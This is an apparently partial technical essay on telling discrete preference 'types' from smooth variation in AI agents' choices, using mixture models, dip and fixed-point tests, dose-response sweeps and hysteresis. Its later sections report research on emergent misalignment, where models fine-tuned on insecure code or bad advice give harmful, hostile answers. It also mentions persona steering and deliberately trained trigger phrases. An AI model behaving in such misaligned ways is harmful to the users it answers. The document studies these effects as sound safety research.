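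This test assumes the logit form. If the change multiplied the odds by sixteen in some episodes and by six in others, the engineer could mistake a smooth spread for two classes or the reverse.

Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) study the general problem of predicting choices from a new menu in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*. A finite number of observed menus places only finitely many restrictions on the mixing distribution, so many distributions usually fit the data perfectly but disagree about a new menu. They therefore estimate the range of predictions compatible with the data. In the bug-fixing example, three choices per episode on the original menu are compatible with any fast share between 10.8% and 21.8% after the sixteenfold change. The two classes give 10.8%, and the mixture of stubborn and coin-tossing episodes gives 21.8%.

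Scheid and colleagues also prove that if the data impose $r$ restrictions, a model with at most $r+2$ preference types can produce any value in the range. An analyst can therefore always find a discrete model that fits perfectly and gives whichever compatible prediction she prefers.

### Discrete estimates of smooth distributions

If the engineer assumes nothing about the shape of the mixing distribution and has a computer find the one that fits best, the result can always be a set of classes. Lindsay (1983), in *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods*, proved that under quite general conditions there is a best-fitting distribution with no more points than there are distinct observations. With $T$ choices on one menu, an episode can show anything from 0 to $T$ careful choices, so $T+1$ classes are enough.

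The proof is geometric. Each value of $p$ gives a list of $T+1$ probabilities, one for each possible result, and a mixing distribution gives a weighted average of such lists. Any such average, even of infinitely many lists, equals a weighted average of at most $T+1$ of them. So for every smooth distribution, some discrete one gives exactly the same probabilities, and no smooth distribution can fit the data better than the best discrete one.

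In *Fast nonparametric near-maximum likelihood estimation of a mixing density*, Chae, Martin and Walker (2017) point out that such estimates are hard to interpret when the true distribution is thought to be smooth. They studied an algorithm that improves a smooth estimate step by step, and proved that the estimates converge to the best-fitting distribution, so the smoothness depends on stopping early.

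Choice modellers routinely use discrete distributions in this way without believing that the types exist. Vij and Krueger built a mixing distribution from a grid of hundreds of points because it can approximate any shape, and it predicted held-out travel choices better than existing continuous mixtures. They mention an earlier model by the economist Kenneth Train that had as many as 233,280 points, which is not evidence that there are 233,280 kinds of car buyer. A model with three classes could be a coarser version of the same approximation, even if three types seem more plausible than thousands.

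Psychologists had this argument over growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how some measurement of them changes over time. Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that a single group with skewed data can look like several classes. These models usually assume a bell-shaped distribution within each class. One bell curve cannot follow a long tail, so adding a second class to cover the tail improves the fit. *Mixture class recovery* calls Bauer and Curran's finding troubling because researchers may keep a solution with several classes when the population has only one group.

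The same thing could easily happen with an agent's logs. Suppose an agent runs about ten tests in most episodes, thirty in some and a hundred in a few, all because one smoothly varying weight on care has a skewed effect on the number of tests. A mixture of bell curves fitted to these counts will probably include a "thorough" class in the tail.

In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a reply to Bauer and Curran, Muthén conceded that BIC cannot distinguish several classes from one skewed group, but argued that the false model can be detected in other ways. When he fitted two classes to their simulated data, the fitted model was much less skewed than the data. A test comparing the skewness of the model and the data rejected the false model essentially every time with 600 people, and between 67% and 77% of the time with 200. When the skew was mild, 600 people were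 not enough. Data from two genuine classes, with means two standard deviations apart, looked almost normal. Whether a distribution looks skewed or nearly normal is therefore poor evidence of whether it contains classes.

Muthén also questioned whether the ambiguity matters. A model with $k-1$ continuous factors can perfectly match the correlations that $k$ classes produce among several measurements, and he regarded the two descriptions as complementary views of the same reality. That is a fair answer for a researcher who wants a useful summary, but it does not help determine whether an agent contains a careful subagent, which is a claim about how the agent works.

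He also noted that a class can predict a later outcome even when classes do not exist. If episodes in the fast class fail a hidden test more often, that does not show the class is real, because failures that rise steadily as the weight on care falls would produce the same result.

Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) explain that such classes can be read either as points that approximate a continuous distribution or as literal subpopulations, which researchers often want them to be. Bauer had argued in *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) that in many applications there are probably no distinct groups. That judgement is about people, and nobody has shown that it also applies to language models.

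### How the continuous model can lose unfairly

The comparison also depends on which continuous model the engineer chose and how well the software fitted it. Sfeir and colleagues note that most applications of continuous mixtures treat the weights on different attributes as independent, while a latent class model automatically allows them to be correlated. Suppose the bug-fixing agent varies smoothly along a single scale from careful to hurried, so that its weight on speed rises as its weight on care falls. A continuous model with independent weights cannot describe this, but a two-class model can approximate it with one class that puts a high weight on care and another that puts a high weight on speed. The discrete model may then fit better because it allows the correlation, even though the agent has no types.

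Independence is not even a neutral starting point, as Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains. Economists can write a model with a separate weight for each attribute, or with one weight and a set of exchange rates. For the bug-fixing agent these are

$$V=\beta_{\text{speed}}\,\text{speed}+\beta_{\text{care}}\,\text{care}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V=\beta_{\text{speed}}\,(\text{speed}+r\,\text{care}),$$

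where $r=\beta_{\text{care}}/\beta_{\text{speed}}$ is the amount of speed that the agent would give up for one more unit of care. With fixed weights, switching between the two forms is like switching from pounds to pence. With randomly varying weights, the form matters. If $\beta_{\text{speed}}$ and $\beta_{\text{care}}$ are independent, episodes that weight speed heavily give up less speed for care. If $\beta_{\text{speed}}$ and $r$ are independent, episodes that weight speed heavily also weight care heavily. An engineer who tried only one of the two could reject the continuous description because of an assumption that she hardly noticed making.

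For latent class models, the two forms are equivalent as long as no class gives speed a weight of exactly zero, so they have the same maximum likelihood. If an engineer fits both and gets different likelihoods, at least one fit has stopped at a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Hess writes that this is common with latent class models, and an engineer can use his result to check for it easily.

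Continuous mixtures have local optima too. In *Get me out of this hole*, Hess, Bunch and Daly (2025) developed a method that systematically searches around an initial solution for better ones. On a well-known data set, it found better solutions for both a latent class model and a continuous mixture, and these could have substantially different policy implications. They observe that most analysts seem to ignore the problem, while others try several starting points. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) gives an algorithm that adds one component at a time and reaches the global optimum, as long as it solves the smaller problem at each step correctly.

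A small lead in likelihood is therefore weak evidence until the engineer has searched equally hard for the best fit of both models. Local optima can change the estimated classes as well as the fit, so she should also check that the careful class has the same weights each time she restarts the search.

### Models flexible enough to fit almost anything

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that a mixed logit model can match the choice probabilities of a utility-maximising population as closely as desired when tastes and unrecorded features of the options vary at random. The theorem assumes that utility is bounded and continuous, that the possible options and characteristics lie within fixed limits, and that ties have zero probability. The same model matches the probabilities for every menu. The result also covers repeated choices, because an analyst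 can treat each possible sequence of choices as a single option.

The theorem lets the analyst build new attributes, such as squares and products, from the measured ones. A model that is linear in a short list of measured attributes, like care and speed, lacks this flexibility. McFadden and Train acknowledge that their theorem gives no practical guide to how many terms a good match requires, and that the data may not identify the model's parameters. The mixing distribution can be continuous or a set of classes, and they report that simple versions, including ones with few classes, have captured quite complex patterns in simulations. They therefore allow a mixed logit to be interpreted either as a description of people with different tastes or simply as a flexible approximation, and a good fit is compatible with both interpretations.

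Economists who model a person as several selves face a more extreme version of this problem. In 2002, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler asked how many selves are needed to explain a set of choices if each self has a fixed ranking and any self may choose from any menu. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has four possible plans. There are six menus of two plans, four menus of three and one of all four, so there are $2^6\times3^4\times4=20{,}736$ possible patterns of choice. A model with one self can explain only 24 of these patterns, one for each possible ranking, while a model with three selves can explain all of them.

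Let $z$ be a plan that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other three plans, we can posit a self that ranks that plan first and $z$ second. When the agent chooses one of those three plans, the self that ranks it first explains the choice. When the agent chooses $z$, at least one other plan must be missing from the menu, and the self that ranks the missing plan first will pick $z$. The same construction works for any number of options $n$ with $n-1$ selves.

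Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also found that as the number of options $n$ grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than $n-1$ selves can explain shrinks towards zero. A model with two selves and ten options therefore places a real restriction on behaviour. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) extended the analysis to selves that combine their utilities into a joint choice, and similarly found that these models can rationalise almost any behaviour if the number of selves is unlimited. The number of selves needed depends on how far the choices depart from those of a single consistent agent.

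An engineer who adds classes until the fit stops improving has set no limit in advance. Reporting how many choice patterns the model could have explained, alongside the fit, would help. Petralia's doctoral thesis on models of bounded rationality describes a way to estimate the fraction of all possible choice patterns that a model can explain. A two-class model that explained the agent's choices would be much more impressive if it could have explained only 1% of patterns than if it could have explained 90%.

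### What fit can reject and what it cannot reach

Fit is still evidence, because it can often rule out restricted models. With twenty choices per episode, if 5% of episodes split evenly, an engineer would be right to discard the two fixed classes, which produce even splits only 0.2% of the time. If the episodes instead clustered around four and sixteen careful choices, with very few in between, she could discard a single bell-shaped spread of log-odds.

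Better data strengthen this reply. Fox and co-authors showed in 2012 that if the attributes of the options vary continuously, choices that follow the logit form can identify the whole mixing distribution. An engineer could approximate continuous variation by trying many values for the time limit and the cost of a failed test. Scheid and colleagues discuss this line of work and describe its assumptions as relatively strong. They list among them the assumption that a finite set of types can represent the distribution. An analyst who relies on that assumption cannot also claim to have discovered the types she recovers.

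Suppose the menus are rich, the logit form is correct, the search has found the best solution, and the data show beyond doubt that the bug-fixing agent has exactly two sets of preference weights. This would establish that the agent has discrete types and, if each episode kept one set of weights throughout, that the types persist for an episode.

A better fit would not show whether the two types come from separate mechanisms or from one mechanism with a setting that lasts for the episode. Scheid and colleagues suggest something like the second for repeated choices by one decision maker, where the components of a mixture may be states such as intent or mood. If the shares and the weights are the same, both kinds of agent give the same probability to every sequence of choices on every menu. They therefore have the same likelihood, BIC and held-out predictions, however many episodes the engineer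 collects. To tell them apart, the engineer has to intervene on the agent or examine its internal workings.

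## Bimodality when the system is intervened on

An engineer can learn more by gradually pushing the bug-fixing agent towards care and watching how its mix of careful and fast episodes changes than by only reading its logs. If the agent has two fixed types, a small push should turn a few fast episodes into careful ones and leave the rest unchanged. If it has one preference weight, the same push should make every episode slightly more careful.

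This is a dose-response experiment, and it has four steps:

1. Choose one input that can vary finely. It might be the number of worked examples of careful jobs in the prompt, the proportion of instructions that stress quality over deadlines, or the strength of a steering direction.
2. At each dose, run many episodes that each contain many comparable choices.
3. Estimate each episode's log-odds of choosing the careful plan, using only that episode's choices.
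4. Plot the estimates at each dose, and check whether episodes jump between two peaks whose shares change or whether a single peak slides across.

The average response to the dose cannot answer the question in step 4. Take the two classes used earlier, which choose the careful plan with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose that the dose changes only their shares, so that the careful class grows from 10% of episodes to 50% and then 90%. The overall rate of careful choices rises from 26% to 50% to 74%. An agent with a single weight would show exactly the same rise if its probability of choosing the careful plan went from 0.26 to 0.5 to 0.74 in every episode. With twenty choices per episode, the two agents look very different:

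| Dose | Agent | 0–7 careful choices | 8–12 careful choices | 13–20 careful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Two classes | 87.1% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Low | One weight | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Middle | Two classes | 48.4% | 3.2% | 48.4% |
| Middle | One weight | 13.2% | 73.7% | 13.2% |
| High | Two classes | 9.7% | 3.2% | 87.1% |
| High | One weight | 0.0% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

The share of evenly split episodes is 3.2% at every dose under the two classes. Psychologists use this pattern to test whether people are switching between two strategies, and van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, call it the fixed-point property. If the two classes have distributions $f_A$ and $f_B$, and the dose $d$ affects only the share $\pi_d$ of class A, then the observed distribution is

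$$f_d(x)=\pi_d f_A(x)+(1-\pi_d)f_B(x).$$

Wherever $f_A$ and $f_B$ are equal, the share has no effect, so the curves for all doses pass through the same point. In the example, they all cross at ten careful choices. With a single sliding weight, the low and middle curves cross between seven and eight careful choices, and the middle and high curves cross between twelve and thirteen. The test needs no assumption about the shape of either class. Most studies apply it to response times, but *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* notes that any behavioural measure can be used.

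In practice, the fixed-point test is not very accurate. In *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023) had 44 people choose between lotteries, sometimes by calculating expected values and sometimes by following their own preference. Because they knew which strategy produced each response time, they could mix the two in known proportions. The test ranked a real change of mixture above a false one at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also got faster during the session, and when this drift coincided with the change of mixture, the test did no better than guessing. More trials per person helped, and an engineer can collect far more data from an agent than from a person.

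Couto and colleagues also report that earlier studies using this test found evidence for two strategies when people switch between tasks, but evidence against two strategies when people trade speed for accuracy. The bug-fixing agent also trades speed for accuracy, although a result about people is only weak evidence about a language model.

A failed fixed-point test rules out only types that stay put. A prompt that stresses quality could enlarge the careful class and also make both classes more careful, in which case there would still be two peaks but both would move. Two peaks can also appear without any types. An agent that starts at random and then repeats its last choice 95% of the time will make the same choice twenty times running in 38% of episodes. The engineer can partly guard against this by copying an episode after its first few steps and asking each copy for a single choice. The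 copies cannot imitate each other, though they may all imitate the steps that came before the split. (Whether an episode stays careful after she removes the dose is a separate test.)

### Counting the peaks

The usual check for a second peak is Hartigan's dip test (1985). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test measures the largest difference between the observed distribution and the best-fitting distribution with one peak. The engineer draws the cumulative curve, which gives the share of episodes whose log-odds fall below each value. A program then finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. To judge whether the dip is too big to be chance, she compares it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which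 is the borderline case between one peak and two.

The test can miss real classes, because two classes do not always produce two peaks. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed log-odds with standard deviation 1 and means at $-m$ and $+m$. By symmetry, the combined curve is level at zero, so zero is either a trough between two peaks or the top of a single one. The second derivative there is

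$$f''(0)=(m^2-1)\,\varphi(m),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It is positive, and zero is a trough, only if $m$ is greater than 1. Two equal normal peaks therefore merge into one when their means lie within two standard deviations of each other. If the shares are unequal, the means have to be further apart still, so the best dose for finding two peaks is one that splits the episodes about evenly.

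Whether two peaks are visible depends on the spread within each class, including estimation error. With $T$ choices per episode and a probability $p$ of choosing the careful plan, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{Tp(1-p)}$. The classes at 0.2 and 0.8 are 2.77 apart in log-odds. Twenty choices give a standard error of 0.56, so the means are about five standard deviations apart and the peaks are obvious. Five choices give a standard error of 1.12, so the means are only about two and a half standard deviations apart. Real variation within a class has a similar effect. If episodes in the same class also differ by a standard deviation of 1, the trough is only about 10% lower than the peaks even with twenty choices per episode, and detecting it would take many episodes.

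An estimate from twenty binary choices can take only 21 values, and in a large sample the dip test will count the resulting lumps as extra peaks. This makes the test's usual uniform benchmark the wrong comparison. The researcher should instead simulate episodes of the same length from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution of log-odds, and compare the observed dip statistic with the simulated ones.

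### Why a smooth weight can look two-peaked

A more serious false positive comes from the shape of the logit formula. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 takes the choice probability from 50% to 88%, but raising them from 4 to 6 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A wide, even spread of log-odds therefore produces probabilities that pile up near 0 and 1.

Suppose the log-odds are uniform from −6 to 6, with no peaks at all. The probability is below 0.1 when the log-odds are below −2.2, and above 0.9 when they are above 2.2. The fraction of episodes in those two regions is

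$$\frac{2\times(6-2.2)}{12}\approx 63\%.$$

The probabilities have density $1/(12p(1-p))$, which is about thirteen times as high at $p=0.02$ as at $p=0.5$. Their histogram would look like strong evidence for a careful type and a fast type. The engineer should therefore run the test on the log-odds, whose density is flat in this example.

To do this she needs repeated choices from each episode, because a single choice gives no estimate of that episode's log-odds. But in the uniform example, 42% of episodes would still be unanimous after twenty choices, and their estimated log-odds would be infinite. Analysts usually add a small correction. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$ in place of $k/n$ for $k$ responses out of $n$, which keeps rates of 0% and 100% finite on a similar scale. With this correction, every unanimous episode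 gets an estimate of about +3.7 or −3.7, whether its true log-odds are 4 or 6 in magnitude. The false peaks therefore return, one at each end of the log-odds histogram.

She can avoid this by varying the menu within each episode, widely enough that even in an extreme episode the agent splits its choices on one version. If the agent answers with a single letter, she can read the probabilities of the two letters directly. The simulated benchmark also helps because it produces the same spikes.

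### Sudden shifts from smooth changes in belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of examples in the prompt that showed a persona, from 0 to 128, and the strength of a steering direction for the same persona, across 33 settings. The five persona domains were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated the experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and measured the probability that the model's yes-or-no answer to a new question matched the persona.

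They treat the model as holding a belief about whether the persona $c$ or its absence $c'$ applies. Examples act as evidence, and steering changes the starting belief. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the log posterior odds, meaning the log-odds of the persona once both doses are in place, are

$$\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's belief with no examples and no steering, $a$ sets the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ sets the effect of examples. A positive $\alpha$ means that each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues fitted these four parameters to part of the data and used them to predict the results at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five domains.

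The equation predicts sudden shifts even though belief changes smoothly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persona's log-odds are $-4+\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The persona's probability is 2% with no examples and 12% with four, then rises quickly to 50% at 16 and 88% at 36 before levelling off. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover from 16 examples to four. Someone who tested only prompts with four examples, with and without steering, would see the probability rise from 12% to 50%. In the real data, the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

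The fit holds for moderate steering, but at high strengths the answers drift towards 50–50, and in another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get here, since many S-shaped curves with a crossover in about the right place would have one.

These results are consistent with both discrete types and a smoothly varying preference. The model's hypotheses are discrete, since the persona either applies or does not, but the weight on each hypothesis is continuous. The equation is also exactly a logit choice model in which one preference for persona-like answers grows smoothly with the dose. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a persona-like answer equals the belief in the persona, so a single answer cannot distinguish a random draw between personas from one intermediate inclination to say yes. The same ambiguity affects other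 steering results, such as the swing from about 5% to 95% that Gilg and colleagues produced in the choices of six personas.

The model is also fitted to averages, and Bigelow and colleagues report that it describes these better than raw behaviour. As the table at the start of this section shows, averages are the same whether peaks exchange shares or one peak slides. It would be more informative to ask the language model many questions after each of the 100 example sequences at the crossover point. The estimated log-odds for each sequence might cluster near zero, or they might split, with some sequences leaving the language model firmly in the persona and others firmly out of it.

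### Peaks that belong to training runs

Two clear peaks can also be real without being evidence about the inside of a model. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. They tested each network on numbers longer than any it had trained on. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned to add long numbers and one of networks that had not. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the result of a typical run jumped.

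They found the same thing in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They randomly reinitialized its last layer 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero on a multiple-choice exam because they failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. When the share of questions was above 20%, every copy scored around the guessing rate or better. The 10% mixture still gave two peaks when Zhao and colleagues replaced exam scores with a continuous measure of error, and the dip test rejected a single peak with $p<0.001$, so saturated scores don't explain the result.

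This is a dose-response experiment in which the units fall into separate peaks, and the share in each peak changes with the dose. But each unit is a separately trained network, so the clusters are groups of networks, not parts of a single network. An engineer with logs from several training runs of the bug-fixing agent should therefore test each trained model separately.

### Whether emergent misalignment starts abruptly

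The intervention can be training itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model went on to give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20% of answers to a selected set of questions, compared with none from the original GPT-4o, and in about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. This mix of answers makes the trained model an obvious candidate for having two types, the usual assistant and a harmful one.

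Some researchers describe the onset of misalignment as a phase transition, a term from physics for a change such as water freezing. Physicists identify phase transitions by tracking a few summary quantities, called order parameters, while varying something like temperature. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that choosing these quantities is much of the difficulty for language models, and proposes a way to detect transitions automatically. Whether misalignment appears to start abruptly can therefore depend on what the researcher measures.

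*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* calls emergent misalignment "a distinct category of phase-transition" in its supplement, because it behaves differently from grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. That difference does not show that the onset is sudden, and the paper's own measurements suggest that it is not. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on flawed or secure code and checked them every ten steps. The two groups separated after about step 40, and from then on the log-probability of misaligned choices rose steadily in the models trained on flawed code.

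Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a sharper change in one model. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no misalignment until step 8 of 40, when it had already learned over 90% of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated quickly. But of twelve open models, only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did so with just one. They set the safe stopping point at the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment. A gradual decline would also produce such a point, because it too becomes significant at some step.

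Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch, who divided the behavioural change during this kind of training into phases. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. If that is right, a sharp transition in a model's overall output could come mostly from a change in writing style.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the claim that misalignment begins abruptly. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes and a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise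 in misalignment and did not recur in later phases. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further misalignment. This depended largely on answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths matched, the model became misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues make a good case against a reproducible internal transition, at least in the one model they trained, but they do not show that misalignment develops gradually. In their first phase, the rate of misaligned answers rose steeply as soon as training on risky advice began, and they measured behaviour only every 25 steps.

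Part of the disagreement is about cut-offs. Betley and colleagues have another AI model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20. The share below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%, which looks like a sudden onset. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving such a cut-off changed the measured rates but not the overall comparison between models before and after training. This supports the finding that misalignment increases, but leaves open how abruptly it does so.

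Continuous measures tend to show broader but smaller changes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. Yet for each model, training had raised the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to an aligned one in at least 49 of 50 pairs. The near-unanimity is partly due to the researchers selecting those pairs from one model's outputs, but nine of ten further pairs also shifted. This looks more like a shift on every question than a complete change on a few.

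Steering gives a similar result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that added a set of persona directions to an untouched model at five increasing strengths. Misaligned answers went from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while random directions of the same size had no effect. In log-odds, the last four values are about −5.8, −2.8, −1.4 and −0.2, so the largest of those steps comes first, even though the percentages rise fastest at the end.

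The share of bad examples in the training data could also serve as the dose, but reported thresholds differ widely. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o deteriorated badly when only 10% of its training answers were wrong, whereas Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure. Different tasks and definitions of misalignment could explain much of the gap, and neither figure shows whether the change at the threshold is a jump.

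Mukherjee and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, across many training runs. They trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field, varied settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, and measured the rate of unsafe answers both in that field and in others. After they transformed both rates with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the results for each pair of fields fell close to a straight line. Two fixed classes whose shares change would give a straight line in ordinary percentages, because both rates would be weighted averages with the same weights. The results therefore favour a smooth propensity that training moves up or down, but only weakly, because the two kinds of line can be hard to tell apart over a limited range and different training runs may also produce different classes.

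Knowing whether misalignment begins suddenly or gradually during training would not settle whether a partly misaligned model has two types. Each checkpoint is a different network, so a sudden jump could be a shift from one single-peaked distribution to another, and a gradual rise could come from a misaligned class whose share slowly grows. To test for two types, researchers would have to stop at one checkpoint and ask several questions in each conversation. Suppose 20% of answers are misaligned. If each answer independently has the same chance of being misaligned, 33% of five-question conversations will contain no misaligned answers and only 0.03% will contain five. If a fifth of conversations are misaligned throughout and the rest are not misaligned at all, the figures will be 80% and 20%.

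## Switching between contexts and persistence after a switch

In a dose-response experiment, the dose stays fixed throughout each episode, but in real jobs it can change partway through. For example, a user of the bug-fixing agent may say halfway through a job that the release is in an hour, and a few messages later that it has moved to next week. If the agent switches from careful to fast after the first message and stays fast after the second, it may look as though control has passed from one part of the agent to another.

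Three mechanisms could produce much the same log. The agent may have a single set of preference weights that responds steeply but smoothly to the deadline. It may have a gate that selects one of several fixed sets of weights based on the context, like the router that Marks and colleagues describe. Or it may have a hidden state that the first message changed and the second did not change back. The mechanisms can combine, since a gate can also have memory, but each implies a prediction that an engineer can test.

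### Steep responses and gates

The simplest test is to try intermediate values of the cue. Let the user's message state how many hours $h$ remain before the release, and suppose the agent has a single weight that varies with $h$, giving log-odds of $3(h-5)$ for choosing the careful plan. It chooses that plan 5% of the time with four hours left and 95% of the time with six, which looks like a switch. With messages at half-hour steps, the rate goes from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%, and at five hours the agent is equally likely to choose either plan at each decision within an episode. A gate between two fixed sets of weights never produces episodes with these intermediate rates, whether it switches sharply at five hours or selects each set in half the episodes there.

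This test depends on step size, because however small the steps are, a smooth response can be steep enough to look like a sudden switch. Some cues also have no obvious halfway point. An engineer can write "4.5 hours", but it's less clear what lies between "this is a prototype" and "this runs in a hospital".

A second test checks whether many preferences change together. If a gate selects weights A with probability $\pi(c)$ at cue $c$ and weights B otherwise, the rate of each behaviour $j$ is

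$$q_j(c)=\pi(c)\,a_j+\big(1-\pi(c)\big)\,b_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q_j(c)-b_j}{a_j-b_j}=\pi(c),$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the rates of that behaviour under the two sets. The right-hand side does not depend on $j$. Running the full tests, reading the documentation and asking before deleting a file should therefore all be halfway between their two extremes at the same cue.

A smooth weight $w$ that affects all three behaviours generally breaks this rule. Suppose their log-odds are $w+2$, $w$ and $w-2$, and the deadline moves $w$ from −4 to 4. When $w$ is zero, the agent runs the full tests 88% of the time, reads the documentation 50% of the time and asks before deleting 12% of the time. Those rates are 87%, 50% and 13% of the way along their ranges, so the behaviours reach their midpoints at different deadlines even though they depend on the same weight. This difference would not show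 up if the behaviours happened to share a midpoint, or if the deadline changed in steps large enough to carry all three across at once.

A clear switch in behavior can occur without any change in the agent's preference weights. An agent that concludes from the message that a website is down may skip tests, documentation and confirmations all at once because delay now does more harm. The engineer can reduce this problem by stating the consequences of delay and keeping them the same while she varies the wording of the deadline. Even a confirmed gate, such as a trigger phrase that researchers deliberately trained into a model, does not show that the two sets of preference weights have separate mechanisms.

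### Sweeping the cue up and back down

To look for a hidden state, the engineer moves the cue in one direction and then back within a single episode, and compares the agent's behaviour on the two paths. In the bug-fixing example, the user keeps postponing the release until ten hours remain, holds it there for a while, and then keeps bringing it forward. A steep response or a gate without memory gives the same behaviour at five hours in both directions. If the behaviour differs, the agent shows hysteresis, the term in physics for this kind of path dependence.

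A continuous state that moves slowly can produce hysteresis, so hysteresis alone is not evidence of discrete types. It is easy to mistake for such evidence because the familiar examples, like a light switch, have two stable settings. For example, an agent might have an internal estimate of the time available that moves a fifth of the way towards the stated deadline after each message, and become careful when that estimate passes five hours. The table compares this agent with two others when the stated deadline changes by one hour or by six minutes per message.

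| Agent | One-hour steps: turns careful / turns fast again | Six-minute steps: turns careful / turns fast again |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, threshold at five hours | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Continuous state that lags behind the cue | 9 / 1 | 5.4 / 4.6 |
| State with two settings that flips at seven and three | 7 / 3 | 7 / 3 |

With one-hour steps, the continuous agent has a wider loop than the two-setting agent. Slowing the sweep separates them, because the continuous agent's lag shrinks in proportion to the speed of the cue, while the two-setting agent's thresholds stay the same. But random sampling weakens this contrast. If the two-setting agent has a 2% chance of flipping to careful at each message between five and seven hours, it will flip early in 4% of fast sweeps but 33% of slow ones, so its average loop shrinks too. Individual episodes can then help tell the agents apart, because the two-setting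 agent's episodes would still contain jumps.

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built a continuous state of this kind and attached it to a language model. The state was an "affect" score with three numbers, which a program updated after every turn from the sentiment of the dialogue and then wrote into the model's prompt. The update rule gave the score momentum:

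$$u_{t+1}=\mu u_t+(1-\mu)(\hat a_t-a_t),\qquad a_{t+1}=a_t+u_{t+1}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the current score, $\hat a_t$ is the sentiment of the latest turn, $u_t$ is the speed at which the score is changing, and $\mu$ is the inertia. In a fixed dialogue of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The hysteresis area, between the falling and rising parts of the score's path, was 4.36 with no inertia, 6.85 with an inertia of 0.8 and 21.19 with an inertia of 0.95. With an inertia of 0.95, the score had not returned to positive by the end of the dialogue in any of five runs. The rule has no separate state for a bad mood, and the score would eventually become positive if the sentiment stayed positive, but the result on its own would look like an agent stuck in a bad mood.

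Subaharan tested one small model, with five runs per condition, and measured the area over time instead of over a cue that rose and then fell back. The control without a state scored zero by construction. These limitations don't affect the relevant finding that a state known to be continuous produced path dependence, and more of it as its inertia rose.

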